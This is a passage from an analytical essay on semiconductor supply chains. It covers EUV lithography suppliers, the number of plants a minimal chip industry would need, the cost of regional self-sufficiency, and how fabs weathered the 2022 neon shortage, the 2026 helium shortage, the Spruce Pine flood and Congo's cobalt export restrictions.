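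Forty-eight machines a year is far more than replacement alone would take. The newest standard model can expose 230 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures (a guess, since the number varies by process), a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month needs a million exposures a month. That would take six machines running nonstop, or perhaps nine in practice. The fleet of a million accelerators from the first section needs only 1,200 processor wafers a month, which is 24,000 exposures, or about 104 hours of work for one machine.

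Such a fleet could manage with two EUV machines, one to make its processors and one as a spare. If each lasted 20 years, ASML would have to build one every ten years, compared with nearly 500 per decade now. The minimum-crew problem from the previous section would still apply.

### What goes into an EUV machine

An EUV machine fires a powerful laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The tin vaporises and gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air absorbs this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum. Extremely precise mirrors direct it onto a mask and then onto the wafer.

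The Boston Consulting Group study counts about 100,000 parts in the machine. Some 32 percent of the suppliers are Dutch, 27 percent are in North America and another 27 percent in Asia. The study picks out six main modules:

- the light source, from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in the United States
- the laser, from Trumpf in Germany
- the optics, from Zeiss in Germany
- the vacuum system, from the British firm Edwards
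- the vessel that houses the light source, from VDL in the Netherlands
- the chuck that holds the wafer still, from Berliner Glas in Germany, which ASML also owns

About 80 percent of ASML's bill of materials comes from outside suppliers, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. ASML does its own manufacturing in nine towns and cities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. It can't build more lithography machines than Zeiss can supply optics for, and a prolonged loss of Zeiss would in effect put ASML out of business. Zeiss and most of the other key suppliers have only a few factories each.

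### Could anyone else learn to do it?

When a stage has only one supplier because the market is small, another firm could supply it too if somebody were willing to pay. ASML says it has so many single suppliers because EUV parts are so specialised that paying two firms to make them is often uneconomic. ASML sells 48 EUV machines a year, so a second maker of EUV mirrors would struggle to earn back its investment. In many cases ASML follows a principle it calls "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that somebody besides the supplier understands how to make the part.

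The time a newcomer would need to replace an existing supplier varies widely. C4F6, an etching gas, comes mainly from three producers in Japan, Russia and South Korea. The Boston Consulting Group study estimates that permanently replacing one of these producers would take two to three years. Rebuilding the capacity of Taiwan's contract chipmakers elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. For design software, tools and chip designs, the study estimates that a new local firm would need 5 to 15 years of research before it had a product to sell.

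EUV took longer to develop than any of these. Researchers first demonstrated it in 1986, and chipmakers only began using it in production in 2018. ASML spent $8 billion on the final stage of development alone. If there is a part of chipmaking that nobody else could learn, it is most likely EUV.

China is now trying to build its own EUV machine. ASML needs an export licence to sell an EUV machine, and in 2021 Khan and colleagues listed EUV among China's greatest weaknesses. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory earlier that year. The prototype produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip, and it lagged behind ASML's machines largely because its optics weren't as good as Zeiss's. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

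If that is right, EUV machines come from a single supplier today, but another company could learn to make them. I estimate that a determined newcomer would need one or two decades.

But the Chinese team had a large industrial economy behind it and people who had done the job before. A small group with neither would have a much harder time, even with complete drawings. ASML reports that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't be recruited from other industries, and that new and existing staff need longer to learn its products as the products become more complex.

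### Where the count stops

A lithography machine contains sensors, motor controllers and computers that all need chips, so toolmakers and fabs depend on each other. The few hundred tools made each year use a negligible share of the world's chips, but supplying the variety they need is difficult. The control chips in a tool are mostly older types that a leading-edge fab doesn't make. According to SEMI, older process nodes still account for 40 percent of chip demand and require separate supply chains.

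Tools also need precision parts, and the makers of those parts need machine tools, special alloys and suppliers of their own. Later rounds of suppliers soon stop mattering in an input-output calculation of labour, but the number of facilities can keep rising long after the amounts of money have become trivial. This is because a factory counts as one whether it sells the industry ten valves or a million. The count levels off only when the same suppliers start to reappear.

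Any total therefore needs a rule for which plants to include. This count includes plants that make the chips, the main materials, the tools and the six main modules of an EUV machine. It excludes plants that make other tool parts, as well as general industry such as steel, bulk chemicals, electricity and transport. The count assumes that one plant is enough for each function and that the chip designs already exist.

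| Function | Plants |
|---|---|
| Processors, memory, advanced packaging, and older chips for control | 4 |
| Fab materials listed by Khan and colleagues: wafers, photoresist, masks, polishing supplies, deposition materials, gases and wet chemicals | 7 |
| Polysilicon, quartz crucibles and mask blanks | 3 |
| Packaging film and the package bases that use it | 2 |
| Tools, one plant for each of nine families | 9 |
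| Main modules of an EUV machine | 6 |
| Total | 31 |

Most of the assumptions behind the 31 keep the count low. A single plant would have to purify every gas, and another would have to make every kind of deposition tool. Khan and colleagues list 42 kinds of tool within the nine families, and a separate plant for each would raise the total to 64. (A few of the 42, such as imprint lithography tools, aren't needed for AI chips.) The 31 also include no spare plants, so a long stoppage at any one would eventually halt the rest.

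Counting the toolmakers' own suppliers makes a much bigger difference. If one in ten of ASML's 5,100 suppliers is essential, that adds about 510 facilities for just one of many toolmakers. Other toolmakers share some of those suppliers, but surely not all. A supply chain that had to replace everything it wore out would probably need between several hundred and a few thousand facilities. The upper end is little more than a guess, because nobody has published a list of which suppliers are essential.

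A designer could lower the count by putting several functions in one building. Giving up EUV and making older chips would also lower it, by removing the six modules and some of the hardest materials. Merging buildings wouldn't reduce the number of skills required, so the number of functions is a better measure of the difficulty than the number of buildings.

### What a self-sufficient region would cost

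The Boston Consulting Group study also estimated the cost of every major region making all its own chips, from materials and tools to packaging. Meeting 2019 demand this way would take $900 billion to $1,225 billion in upfront investment worldwide, plus $45 billion to $125 billion a year in extra operating costs. Chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 percent. The study's two-page summary, Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), gives the investment as "at least $1 trillion", which is more than the low end of the study's range.

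The United States would have to invest $350 billion to $420 billion of the total and China $175 billion to $250 billion. These figures cover only what each country lacks, so the American one excludes the cost of the toolmakers and chip designers the country already has. A region starting from nothing would pay more. The estimates also exclude the cost of failed attempts, and leading-edge fabs have become considerably more expensive since 2019.

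The range depends mainly on whether each regional market has one company (the low end) or three (the high end). Going from one to three raises the cost of fabs and packaging plants only from $755 billion to $785 billion. But it triples the cost of developing designs, software and tools, from $130 billion to $400 billion, because each firm has to learn everything for itself. A region that wanted only a fortieth of the chips could avoid most of the cost of fabs, but it would still have to pay for that development.

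The study also estimates the cost of a much smaller plan, in which the United States builds two or three advanced fabs to supply critical users such as defence, telecoms and government data centres. Building and running them for ten years would cost $55 billion to $65 billion. They would cover 9 percent of American chip consumption and still depend on foreign tools and materials.

Experienced staff also can't be hired immediately, even with enough money. SEMI, which represents the firms that would get much of this investment, warns that there is no quick way to move or train enough engineers for several new regional industries at once.

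## Helium and neon when war cut the supply

Fabs depend on neon and helium, and recent wars have suddenly cut the supply of both. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut off much of the world's neon, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 cut off about a third of the world's helium. Nobody has reported a large fab stopping for lack of either gas.

### What the gases do in a fab

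Helium and neon hardly react with anything, and neither ends up in the finished chip. Fabs use helium mainly for cooling. Etching heats the wafer, and the shape of the cut depends on the temperature, so the etching tool blows helium into the thin gap between the wafer and the plate that holds it. The helium carries heat from the wafer to the plate. A fab may etch the same wafer hundreds of times, according to a consultant quoted in Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*, and the temperature has to match from one wafer to the next.

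Hydrogen is the only gas that conducts heat better than helium, but it is far too reactive to use. With any other gas, the wafer would cool more slowly, so the fab would process fewer wafers an hour, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Less Helium In Semiconductor Manufacturing*. In principle, a fab could probably run some of its etching steps slowly with another cooling gas, but its engineers would have to rework the settings for each step.

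Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* lists two more uses. Helium atoms slip through holes too small for larger atoms, so technicians use the gas to find leaks in vacuum chambers. Deposition tools also use helium as a carrier gas, which sweeps reactive vapours into the chamber without reacting with them.

Neon is the main gas in the lasers for deep-ultraviolet lithography, the older method that fabs still use for many layers of even the newest chips. The newer EUV machines don't need these lasers. Neon makes up more than 95 percent of the laser's gas mixture, which also contains a little argon or krypton and a trace of fluorine. An electric discharge briefly joins the other gases into molecules, which give off ultraviolet light as they break apart. This doesn't use up the neon, but impurities build up in the mixture, so the laser regularly needs fresh gas.

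Both gases have to be very pure. Grade-A helium, the ordinary commercial standard, is 99.997 percent pure, which allows 30 parts per million of impurities. Fabs buy "6N" (six nines) helium, which is 99.9999 percent pure and allows one part per million. Neon for lasers is typically 99.999 percent pure. A fab may take months to approve a new supplier.

### How much a fab uses

Chipmakers don't publish the helium consumption of individual fabs, but Samsung has disclosed enough for a rough estimate. One of its production lines has a system that captures used helium, purifies it and returns it to the tools. This saves about 4.7 tonnes (27,700 cubic metres) a year, according to Samsung's *Using Recycled Materials*. Installing the system on every line would cut the company's helium use by 18.6 percent, according to a projection in TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026). If the system saves the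 same share on the first line, that line uses about 149,000 cubic metres a year, or roughly 400 a day.

This estimate can be checked against world output. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts world helium production at 190 million cubic metres in 2025. About a quarter of all helium goes to chip companies, according to an analyst quoted by Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. That is about 48 million cubic metres, enough for 320 lines like Samsung's. The world has several hundred fabs, many of them smaller, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

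Fabs use much less neon than helium. The world produces about 800,000 cubic metres of neon a year. Even if fabs used all of it, 320 lines would average 2,500 cubic metres a year each, less than 2 percent of the helium each uses.

### The shutdown of Ras Laffan

Qatar made 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world total. The helium comes from Ras Laffan, a coastal industrial complex with the world's largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant. Natural gas there contains a little helium, which stays a gas when the plant chills the rest into a liquid.

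The war began on 28 February 2026. After Iranian drone attacks, Qatar's state gas company halted production on 2 March and declared force majeure on 4 March, a notice that it couldn't meet its contracts for reasons beyond its control. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reports that more strikes on 18 and 19 March cut the country's annual helium exports by 14 percent and did damage that would take years to repair.

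The damage therefore explains only a small part of the loss. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only route from Qatar to the open sea. Two of Qatar's three helium plants run on gas left over from making LNG, and an LNG plant has to stop once its storage tanks are full. The closure would have shut those two plants even if no drone had hit them.

Spot prices for helium doubled within three weeks. Spot sales normally make up only about 2 percent of the market, because most buyers have long-term contracts, but contract customers paid more too. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced average price increases of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

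Chipmakers could easily afford the rise in helium prices. Helium cost about $500 per thousand cubic feet before the war, and analysts warned in March that it could reach $2,000. At that price, the Samsung line's annual helium bill would rise from $2.7 million to $10.7 million. A fab that depreciates $15 billion of tools over five years writes off about $8 million a day, so a year of helium at the higher price would cost it less than two idle days.

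### Containers, stocks and days of cover

Money helped less with transport. Helium travels as a liquid, at about −269°C, in insulated containers that keep it cold for 35 to 48 days. After that it warms up and escapes through relief valves. The world has only about 2,000 of these containers, which cost about $1 million each, and the closure of the strait trapped about 200 of them. Gas companies had to send others to wherever they could still buy helium. Phil Kornbluth, a consultant to the helium industry, expected this rearrangement to be the worst part of the shortage.

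In the meantime, fabs relied on their stocks. *Under Qatar's Shadow* and TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026) collected these figures from the Asian press:

| Holder | Reported helium stock | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | More than two months | March |
| Winbond (Taiwanese memory maker) | One to two quarters, its usual reserve of critical gases | March |
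| Samsung and SK hynix | About six months | March |
| South Korea, according to its government | About four months | April |
| Japan, according to its government | Until early May | April |

Some estimates of how long chipmakers' helium stocks would last seem too long, given the limits of the containers. Chipmakers can store only about a month and a half of helium before it starts to warm up, according to a former gas executive quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026). SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others* suggests that the longer estimates probably include helium that companies had under contract but hadn't yet received. Solid materials such as high-purity quartz, however, can be stored for years.

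How long a stock lasts also depends on recycling. If deliveries stop completely, the days of cover are

D = S / (u × (1 − r))

where S is the stock, u is the amount the tools use each day, and r is the share of it that the fab recycles. Suppose the Samsung line uses 400 cubic metres a day and has 24,000 in stock, enough for 60 days without recycling. If it recycles 18.6 percent, it needs only 326 cubic metres of new gas a day, and the stock lasts 74 days. If it could recycle 85 percent, it would need 60 a day and could run for 400 days.

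Sources disagree about how much helium chipmakers recycle, and it is unclear which rate is realistic. TrendForce's April article gives a recovery rate of 80 to 90 percent at TSMC's leading fabs. But the consultant in Scientific American said that chipmakers weren't recycling helium at all, and Samsung describes its system, which covered a single line in 2025, as the industry's first. The high figure may be the share of captured gas that a recycling system recovers, with fabs capturing only part of what they use. The lower rate is safer for planning. A company that reports two months of stock may already have allowed for recycling, so adjusting that figure for recycling could count it twice.

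In 2026 deliveries didn't stop completely. If q cubic metres a day still arrive, the stock lasts S / (u × (1 − r) − q) days. South Korea bought about 65 percent of its imported helium from Qatar. If the line in the example lost 65 percent of its deliveries, it would take 212 cubic metres a day from its stock and could run for 113 days. Kornbluth estimated a net worldwide shortage of only about 15 percent, since the market had a 15 percent surplus before the war. If the line lost 15 percent of its deliveries, its stock would last more than a year.

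### The early warnings and what happened

Some early headlines suggested a much shorter time. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* appeared nine days after the halt. The two weeks was Kornbluth's estimate of when gas distributors might have to start moving equipment and rechecking suppliers, not a prediction that fabs would stop. Aris (2026), in *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*, correctly warned that fabs would have to shut down if helium supplies dried up, but didn't say how likely that was. The same article quotes the credit-rating agency Fitch, which thought a disruption of more than about six weeks could exhaust the buffers and, in severe cases, force chipmakers to reschedule production.

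On 23 April 2026, seven weeks after the halt, the consultancy Oxford Economics wrote in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* that it didn't expect severe disruption, because chipmakers had other sources, reserves and recycling, and could outbid other industries. It also warned that a longer war would strain supplies of more materials and that one missing input could halt a production line.

After ten weeks, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip production or sales. However, GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected that securing its supplies would reduce its margin by about half a percentage point in each quarter of 2026. In June, the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on production, and TSMC still expected no significant impact. By the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South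 Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions to production, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026).

Other users did run short. In April, suppliers told some customers to expect half their normal deliveries, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026). Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026) describes a Boston imaging centre whose supplier could provide no liquid helium, and Japanese laboratories that had to switch off instruments because they couldn't recycle the gas. Suppliers gave priority to chip fabs and hospitals.

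That priority was probably enough to protect the fabs. Without Qatar, the world still produced about 127 million cubic metres of helium a year, more than two and a half times what the chip industry uses. Underground caverns also held more helium than the industry uses in a year, according to the analyst in Petroni and Orru's article. The largest new cavern, in Texas, can hold about 83 million cubic metres, more than Qatar produces in a year.

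Getting the gas to Asia took a few months. Samsung and SK hynix signed additional long-term contracts with Linde and Air Products, two large gas companies with American sources, and accepted higher prices. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of noble gases, including helium, to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

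Taiwan may have had the most helium to replace. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwanese chipmakers got nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025. TrendForce's March article puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at about 30 percent, but the Oman Observer article, from the New York Times, also reports that Qatar supplied most of it. If the higher figure is right, Taiwan, the world's most important chipmaking centre, kept running after losing most of its usual helium supply.

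### Helium supply in late 2026

The shortage hasn't ended. Russia restricted helium exports in April and China temporarily banned them in July, both to protect their own supply. According to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, Qatar's exports were still severely curtailed in October, and the American government made more federal finance available to helium producers.

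Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that about 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still cut off. A chemist interviewed for the article hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted allocations, but it didn't report any lost output.

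Nine months after the halt, there is no public report of a fab cutting output for lack of helium. Most of the evidence comes from chipmakers and the analysts who follow them, so a small fab could have slowed down without attracting notice. Silicon Semiconductor's *IDTechEx looks at sustainable helium use* says chipmakers reduced production in earlier helium shortages, though it gives no names or amounts.

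Qatar's energy minister expects the two damaged LNG units to restart after repairs between the middle and end of 2029, according to Varghese (2026), in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*. In June, a source told Reuters that the undamaged units could reach full output within a month, as gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) reported. But that depends on ships being able to pass through the strait.

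### The neon shortage of 2022

Neon makes up about 18 millionths of the air. Large air separation plants, usually those supplying oxygen to steelworks, collect it as a by-product. Before the 2022 invasion, Ukrainian companies purified crude neon from steelworks in Russia and Ukraine. Common estimates are that they produced about half of the world's laser-grade neon. The two main purifiers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped work in the first weeks of the war. The price of neon rose several-fold.

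Chipmakers were better prepared than Ukraine's share of the neon supply suggests. Neon prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and laser makers had responded by reducing the gas their machines needed. Many chipmakers had months of neon in stock. Neon is easier to store than helium because the quantities are small. A 50-litre cylinder at 150 bar holds about 7.5 cubic metres, so even a line using 2,500 cubic metres a year would need about one cylinder a day. The neon is also kept at room temperature, so it doesn't boil away.

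Asian producers replaced much of the lost supply. China, which has the world's largest steel industry, already had plants that could collect neon, and its purifiers sold more to chipmakers abroad. In South Korea, SK hynix, the gas company TEMC and the steelmaker POSCO had together developed a way to produce neon locally by late 2022, KED Global reported. No major chipmaker is on record as having stopped production for lack of neon, although there is little public evidence about smaller fabs.

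Fabs later began recycling the neon from their lasers, which they used to vent into the air. SK hynix and TEMC now collect the used gas in a tank and purify it. In 2024 they were recovering 72.7 percent and aiming for 77 percent, according to KED Global. By the days-of-cover formula, a stock lasts 3.7 times as long with 72.7 percent recovery as it would without recycling, and 4.3 times as long with 77 percent. Samsung planned to meet 75 percent of its lithography needs with recycled gas from the following year, according to KED Global's *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing*.

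Recycling won't work for every material. SK hynix plans to recycle only substances that chipmaking leaves chemically unchanged, such as helium, neon and hydrogen. Many etching gases break down in the tool, so a fab has to keep buying them.

Neon from Russia and Ukraine was still scarce in 2025, according to Goodin, but world production held steady at about 800 million litres. New air separation plants that can produce rare gases have opened or are under development, mostly in Asia. Chipmakers adapted to the loss of their main supplier within a couple of years.

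### Who replaced the lost gas

In both wars, most of the work of keeping fabs supplied was done by people outside them. They ran American gas wells and purification plants, moved containers between continents, negotiated contracts and built new equipment at steelworks. Laboratories and other users also gave up some of their helium. Neither war shows how long fabs could have kept running without these people.

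The wars also left most other supplies intact. In March 2026 South Korea's government was checking the supply of 14 chipmaking materials and kinds of equipment that came largely from the Middle East. One was bromine, 90 percent of which came from Israel. If several had run out at once, the same engineers and purchasing staff would have had to replace them all.

A much smaller economy would also struggle to get helium and neon, because both are by-products of other industries. Ras Laffan stopped making most of its helium when ships could no longer take away its LNG, and it would also have stopped if nobody had wanted LNG. Neon supply similarly depends on steelworks' demand for oxygen. A society that kept only its chip industry would have to run gas wells and air separation plants just for the fabs.

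The plants could be small. According to Semiconductor Engineering, natural gas is generally worth processing for helium if it contains at least 0.3 percent. At that concentration, the Samsung line's 149,000 cubic metres of helium a year would take about 50 million cubic metres of natural gas, a tiny amount for a gas field. The line also needs at most 2,500 cubic metres of neon a year, which a plant could extract from about 16,000 cubic metres of air an hour if it captured all the neon. Large fabs already need air separation plants for their nitrogen.

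The count of 31 plants in the previous section included only one for all gases. Helium comes from underground and neon from the air, so they need separate plants, which raises the total to at least 32. If the fab had no second source of helium, it would have 74 days to repair a broken helium plant, given the stock and recycling rate in the example above.

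## High-purity quartz and cobalt

Quartz and cobalt are solids, so they are easier to stockpile than helium, but each comes mostly from one place. Two companies in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce most of the quartz pure enough for growing chip-grade silicon crystals, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines nearly three-quarters of the world's cobalt. A hurricane stopped both quartz companies in September 2024, and Congo has restricted cobalt exports since February 2025, but chip production continued through both disruptions.

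### What a quartz crucible does

Wafer makers melt polysilicon in a bowl of fused quartz, which is quartz turned to glass. The bowls are up to 36 inches (91 centimetres) across. Silicon melts at 1,414°C, and the quartz softens at that temperature, so a graphite holder supports the bowl from outside. A machine dips a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls it up while turning it. Silicon freezes onto the seed in the same crystal pattern and forms the ingot.

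Fused quartz is one of the very few materials that can hold molten silicon without spoiling it. It is an oxide of silicon, which limits contamination, according to Momentive Technologies' *Crucible Products*. However, the crucible wall slowly dissolves, and its impurities go into the melt. If 2 kilograms of quartz with 10 parts per million of impurities dissolve into 300 kilograms of silicon, they add 67 parts per billion to the melt. Quartz with 50 parts per million would add 333 parts per billion.

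Those amounts matter because wafer makers add boron to set how well the silicon conducts, and many wafers contain only a few tens of boron atoms per billion. As the crystal freezes, it leaves most metals behind in the melt but takes in much of the boron and phosphorus. Sodium and potassium make the glassy wall crystallise, and a flake that breaks off and touches the ingot can ruin the single crystal. Buyers therefore set limits for individual elements as well as for the total.

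A crucible for chip-grade silicon usually lasts one run of several days. By then its wall has thinned, and it cracks as it cools. Solar companies accept less perfect crystals, so they often refill a hot crucible and pull several ingots from it. A finished wafer weighs about 130 grams, and cropping and sawing waste a lot of silicon, so a 300-kilogram melt yields roughly 1,000 wafers. If a large crucible weighs 50 kilograms, each wafer uses up about 50 grams of quartz.

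The silicon in chips starts as much more ordinary quartz, which chemical plants purify later. Globaia traces Spruce Pine quartz into ingots and wafers, but this quartz doesn't become part of the chip. Fabs also use high-purity quartz for furnace tubes and for the racks, called boats, that hold wafers inside the furnaces. These parts also wear out.

### The flood at Spruce Pine

The two companies are Sibelco, which is Belgian, and The Quartz Corp, which mines in Spruce Pine and purifies much of its quartz in Norway. Both stopped work on 26 September 2024, before Hurricane Helene arrived, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production*. The storm then closed roads and railways and cut off electricity and mobile phone service.

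The mines were not badly damaged. Sibelco had only minor damage and lost no finished stock, but it needed power restored, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. It restarted production and shipments on 10 October, after two weeks, but took longer to reach full capacity. Meanwhile, Sibelco and its contractors cleared debris, repaired roads and helped the town restart its water supply.

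The Quartz Corp (2024) found that most of the damage was to its ancillary units. It later restarted in phases, and expected to take some weeks to return to normal while up to a quarter of its workforce helped the community. It had large stocks of unpurified quartz in Norway, so purification could continue without the mine. The company and others further down the supply chain also had reserves of finished quartz.

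Those stocks were enough. *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, an analysis by Chen, Thomas and Johnson for the consultancy CRU, found no acute market problems and noted that companies keep relatively high stocks because the market has so few suppliers. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* called the effect on semiconductor markets "virtually non-existent".

It helped that the storm hit after demand for high-purity quartz had fallen. Solar companies had driven the average price from under $10 a kilogram to over $20 in 2022 and 2023, but by 2024 China had too many solar factories. Warehouses might have held less quartz if the storm had hit two years earlier. The two-week stoppage was also too short to show what would happen if Spruce Pine closed for good.

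### Does all chipmaking depend on Spruce Pine?

Ethan Mollick, a management professor, popularised the claim that the world's chip industry depends on a single road in Spruce Pine. Tyson's *The world's semiconductor industry hinges on a single quartz factory* reports that Mollick acknowledged companies can make equally pure quartz synthetically. He expected a sudden closure to cause "pretty catastrophic" disruption for a few years while manufacturers expanded.

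The claim is close to true for crucibles today. Chen and colleagues say only Sibelco and The Quartz Corp can produce the best grades economically and at scale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* adds Russian Quartz, which can make modest volumes. Goodin's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026) lists several other countries that produce high-purity quartz, including Australia, Brazil, Canada and India. But "high-purity" covers anything with less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and much of it isn't good enough for a chip-grade crucible.

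China is the most serious challenger. In April 2025 its government announced over 35 million tons of reserves in Henan and Xinjiang. Early tests reached 99.995 to 99.998 percent purity, or 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with under 10 for Spruce Pine quartz. Another discovery followed in 2026, in Tibet (Bela, 2026, *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China's self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials*). The Chinese producer Pacific Quartz makes tubes, boats and other parts for fabs. It already supplies the toolmakers Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and by September 2026 a Chinese memory maker had approved its products, but it hasn't matched Spruce Pine in crucibles for chip-grade silicon. The same month, the materials company Grandit announced a $164 million investment in semiconductor-grade quartz, according to Yicai Global's *China's Grandit Jumps on USD164 Million Plan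 to Boost Domestic High-Purity Quartz* (2026).

Synthetic quartz is the better argument against the claim because it doesn't need a special deposit. Goodin says cultured quartz, which manufacturers grow as crystals, can replace natural quartz but rarely does because of its price, about $200 a kilogram in 2025. Natural high-purity quartz cost at most $12 a kilogram. The material for a 50-kilogram crucible would cost $10,000 instead of $600. That adds less than $10 per wafer, and a finished leading-edge wafer sells for well over $10,000. Crucible makers can also reduce the cost by using synthetic quartz only for the inner layer, which touches the melt.

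The difficulty would be producing enough of it quickly. The chip industry uses the equivalent of somewhat over 100 million 300-millimetre wafers a year, so at 50 grams of crucible quartz per wafer it needs about 5,000 tonnes. The United States, which relies on imports for more than half of its cultured quartz, imported 70 tonnes in 2025. New suppliers would also need approval. *When the Chips Are Down*, an essay from the consultancy BRG, warns companies to check whether a substitute is technically qualified or merely available. Qualifying a crucible means growing crystals in it and testing the wafers.

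Wafer makers could outbid solar companies for quartz, as chipmakers outbid other users for helium. Chen and colleagues put solar demand at 65,000 tonnes in 2023, about 13 times the estimate for chips. Only part of this is the best grade, but together with existing stocks it might cover much of the gap while synthetic production grew. A permanent closure would probably make wafers scarce and expensive for a few years, but it wouldn't end chipmaking.

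### Cobalt in chip wiring

Chip wiring is mostly copper. When the wires are very narrow, copper doesn't fill the trenches well, and its atoms drift under a strong current until gaps open in the wire, an effect called electromigration. A cobalt liner a few nanometres thick helps the copper spread evenly through the trench, and a cobalt cap on top of the finished wire holds the atoms in place.

Some chipmakers also use cobalt for contacts, the short vertical plugs that join a transistor to the wiring. Tungsten, the older choice, needs a barrier layer that takes up much of a narrow hole. Cobalt can work with a thinner barrier, which leaves more room for metal that conducts well. Intel also used cobalt for the finest wires in its 10 nm process, but it returned to copper with a cobalt liner and cap in a later process. Chipmakers can therefore change how they use cobalt, but they have to redesign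 and retest the wiring each time.

Each wafer needs very little cobalt. A film 10 nanometres thick across a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 6 milligrams. Fifteen such films, one for each copper layer in a leading-edge chip, weigh less than a tenth of a gram. Real liners are thinner, but contacts need more metal, and deposition and polishing waste most of the cobalt. If the fab buys ten times as much as the films contain, it needs about one gram per wafer.

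At one gram each, 10 million advanced wafers a year would take 10 tonnes of cobalt. The number of wafers is a rough guess, and the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, it is very small compared with the 270,000 tonnes mined worldwide in 2025 (Cobalt Institute, *Cobalt Market Report 2025*, 2026). Batteries take roughly three-quarters of all cobalt, or 20,000 times the estimate for chips. An electric car with a nickel-based battery might contain 8 kilograms, so 10 tonnes would supply 1,250 cars.

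Purity matters much more than quantity. Cobalt for chips needs two steps that a battery factory doesn't require. It has to be purified to remove elements that would harm the transistors, and for many films, a chemical company must also turn the metal into a compound that evaporates cleanly so that a deposition tool can use it.

### Congo's export bans and quotas

Congo banned cobalt exports in February 2025 because an oversupply had pushed prices down. In October it replaced the ban with quotas for 21 mining companies, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report Q4 2025* (2026). The quota for 2026 and 2027 is 96,600 tonnes a year, which S&P Global calculated to be 48 percent of the country's 2024 production. In June 2026, the regulator decided to take back companies' unused first-half quotas and give them to a state-controlled entity, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws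 unused cobalt export quotas* (2026).

The restrictions cut Congo's cobalt exports to 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, from more than 145,000 in the same period of 2024, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). The price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main export, more than quadrupled, then nearly halved from its peak in April 2026. The government responded with a second export ban, which began on 30 November and which it plans to review after four months. This ban covers cobalt from every kind of mining, including small-scale digging, according to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026).

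Press coverage of these restrictions is mostly about batteries and could easily miss trouble at a small fab, so the quantities are better evidence. Indonesia, which Congo's ban doesn't affect, mined 42,500 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, more than 4,000 times the estimate for chips. Price is not an obstacle either, since the gram of cobalt for one wafer costs five cents at $50 a kilogram and would cost twenty cents if the price quadrupled. Makers of chip-grade cobalt that depended on one Congolese source could have had trouble, but they would have needed only a small amount from another supplier.

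Indonesia's cobalt supply, the main alternative to Congo's, is also vulnerable because its plants extract the metal with sulphuric acid, and the Iran war has raised the cost of sulphur. The war also affected helium, so shortages of different materials can share a cause.

### Ore, purification and the workforce

Chen and colleagues expect the supply of high-end quartz to grow slowly, more because few deposits compare with Spruce Pine than because processing capacity is limited. Good ore matters because it needs less purification. Silicon and oxygen are the two most common elements in the Earth's crust, and a producer willing to spend more can start from worse material or make the quartz chemically.

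The harder part of supplying cobalt for chips is the final purification and the chemistry that follows. Ore and ordinary refining are hardly constraints. According to the Cobalt Institute, 65 refineries produce 88 percent of the world's refined cobalt. They average about 3,200 tonnes a year each, so one of them produces 10 tonnes in little more than a day.

The quartz workforce probably numbers in the hundreds or low thousands. If each of the two companies has one mining site and one purification plant, and each site keeps 30 posts filled day and night at five people per post, they employ 600 people in total, though the number of posts is a guess. If 300,000 people mine and refine cobalt, including the many Congolese who dig by hand, the chip industry's proportional share is the work of 11 people. A mine and refinery could not run with so few, so a dedicated supply would need a minimum crew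 of perhaps a few hundred.

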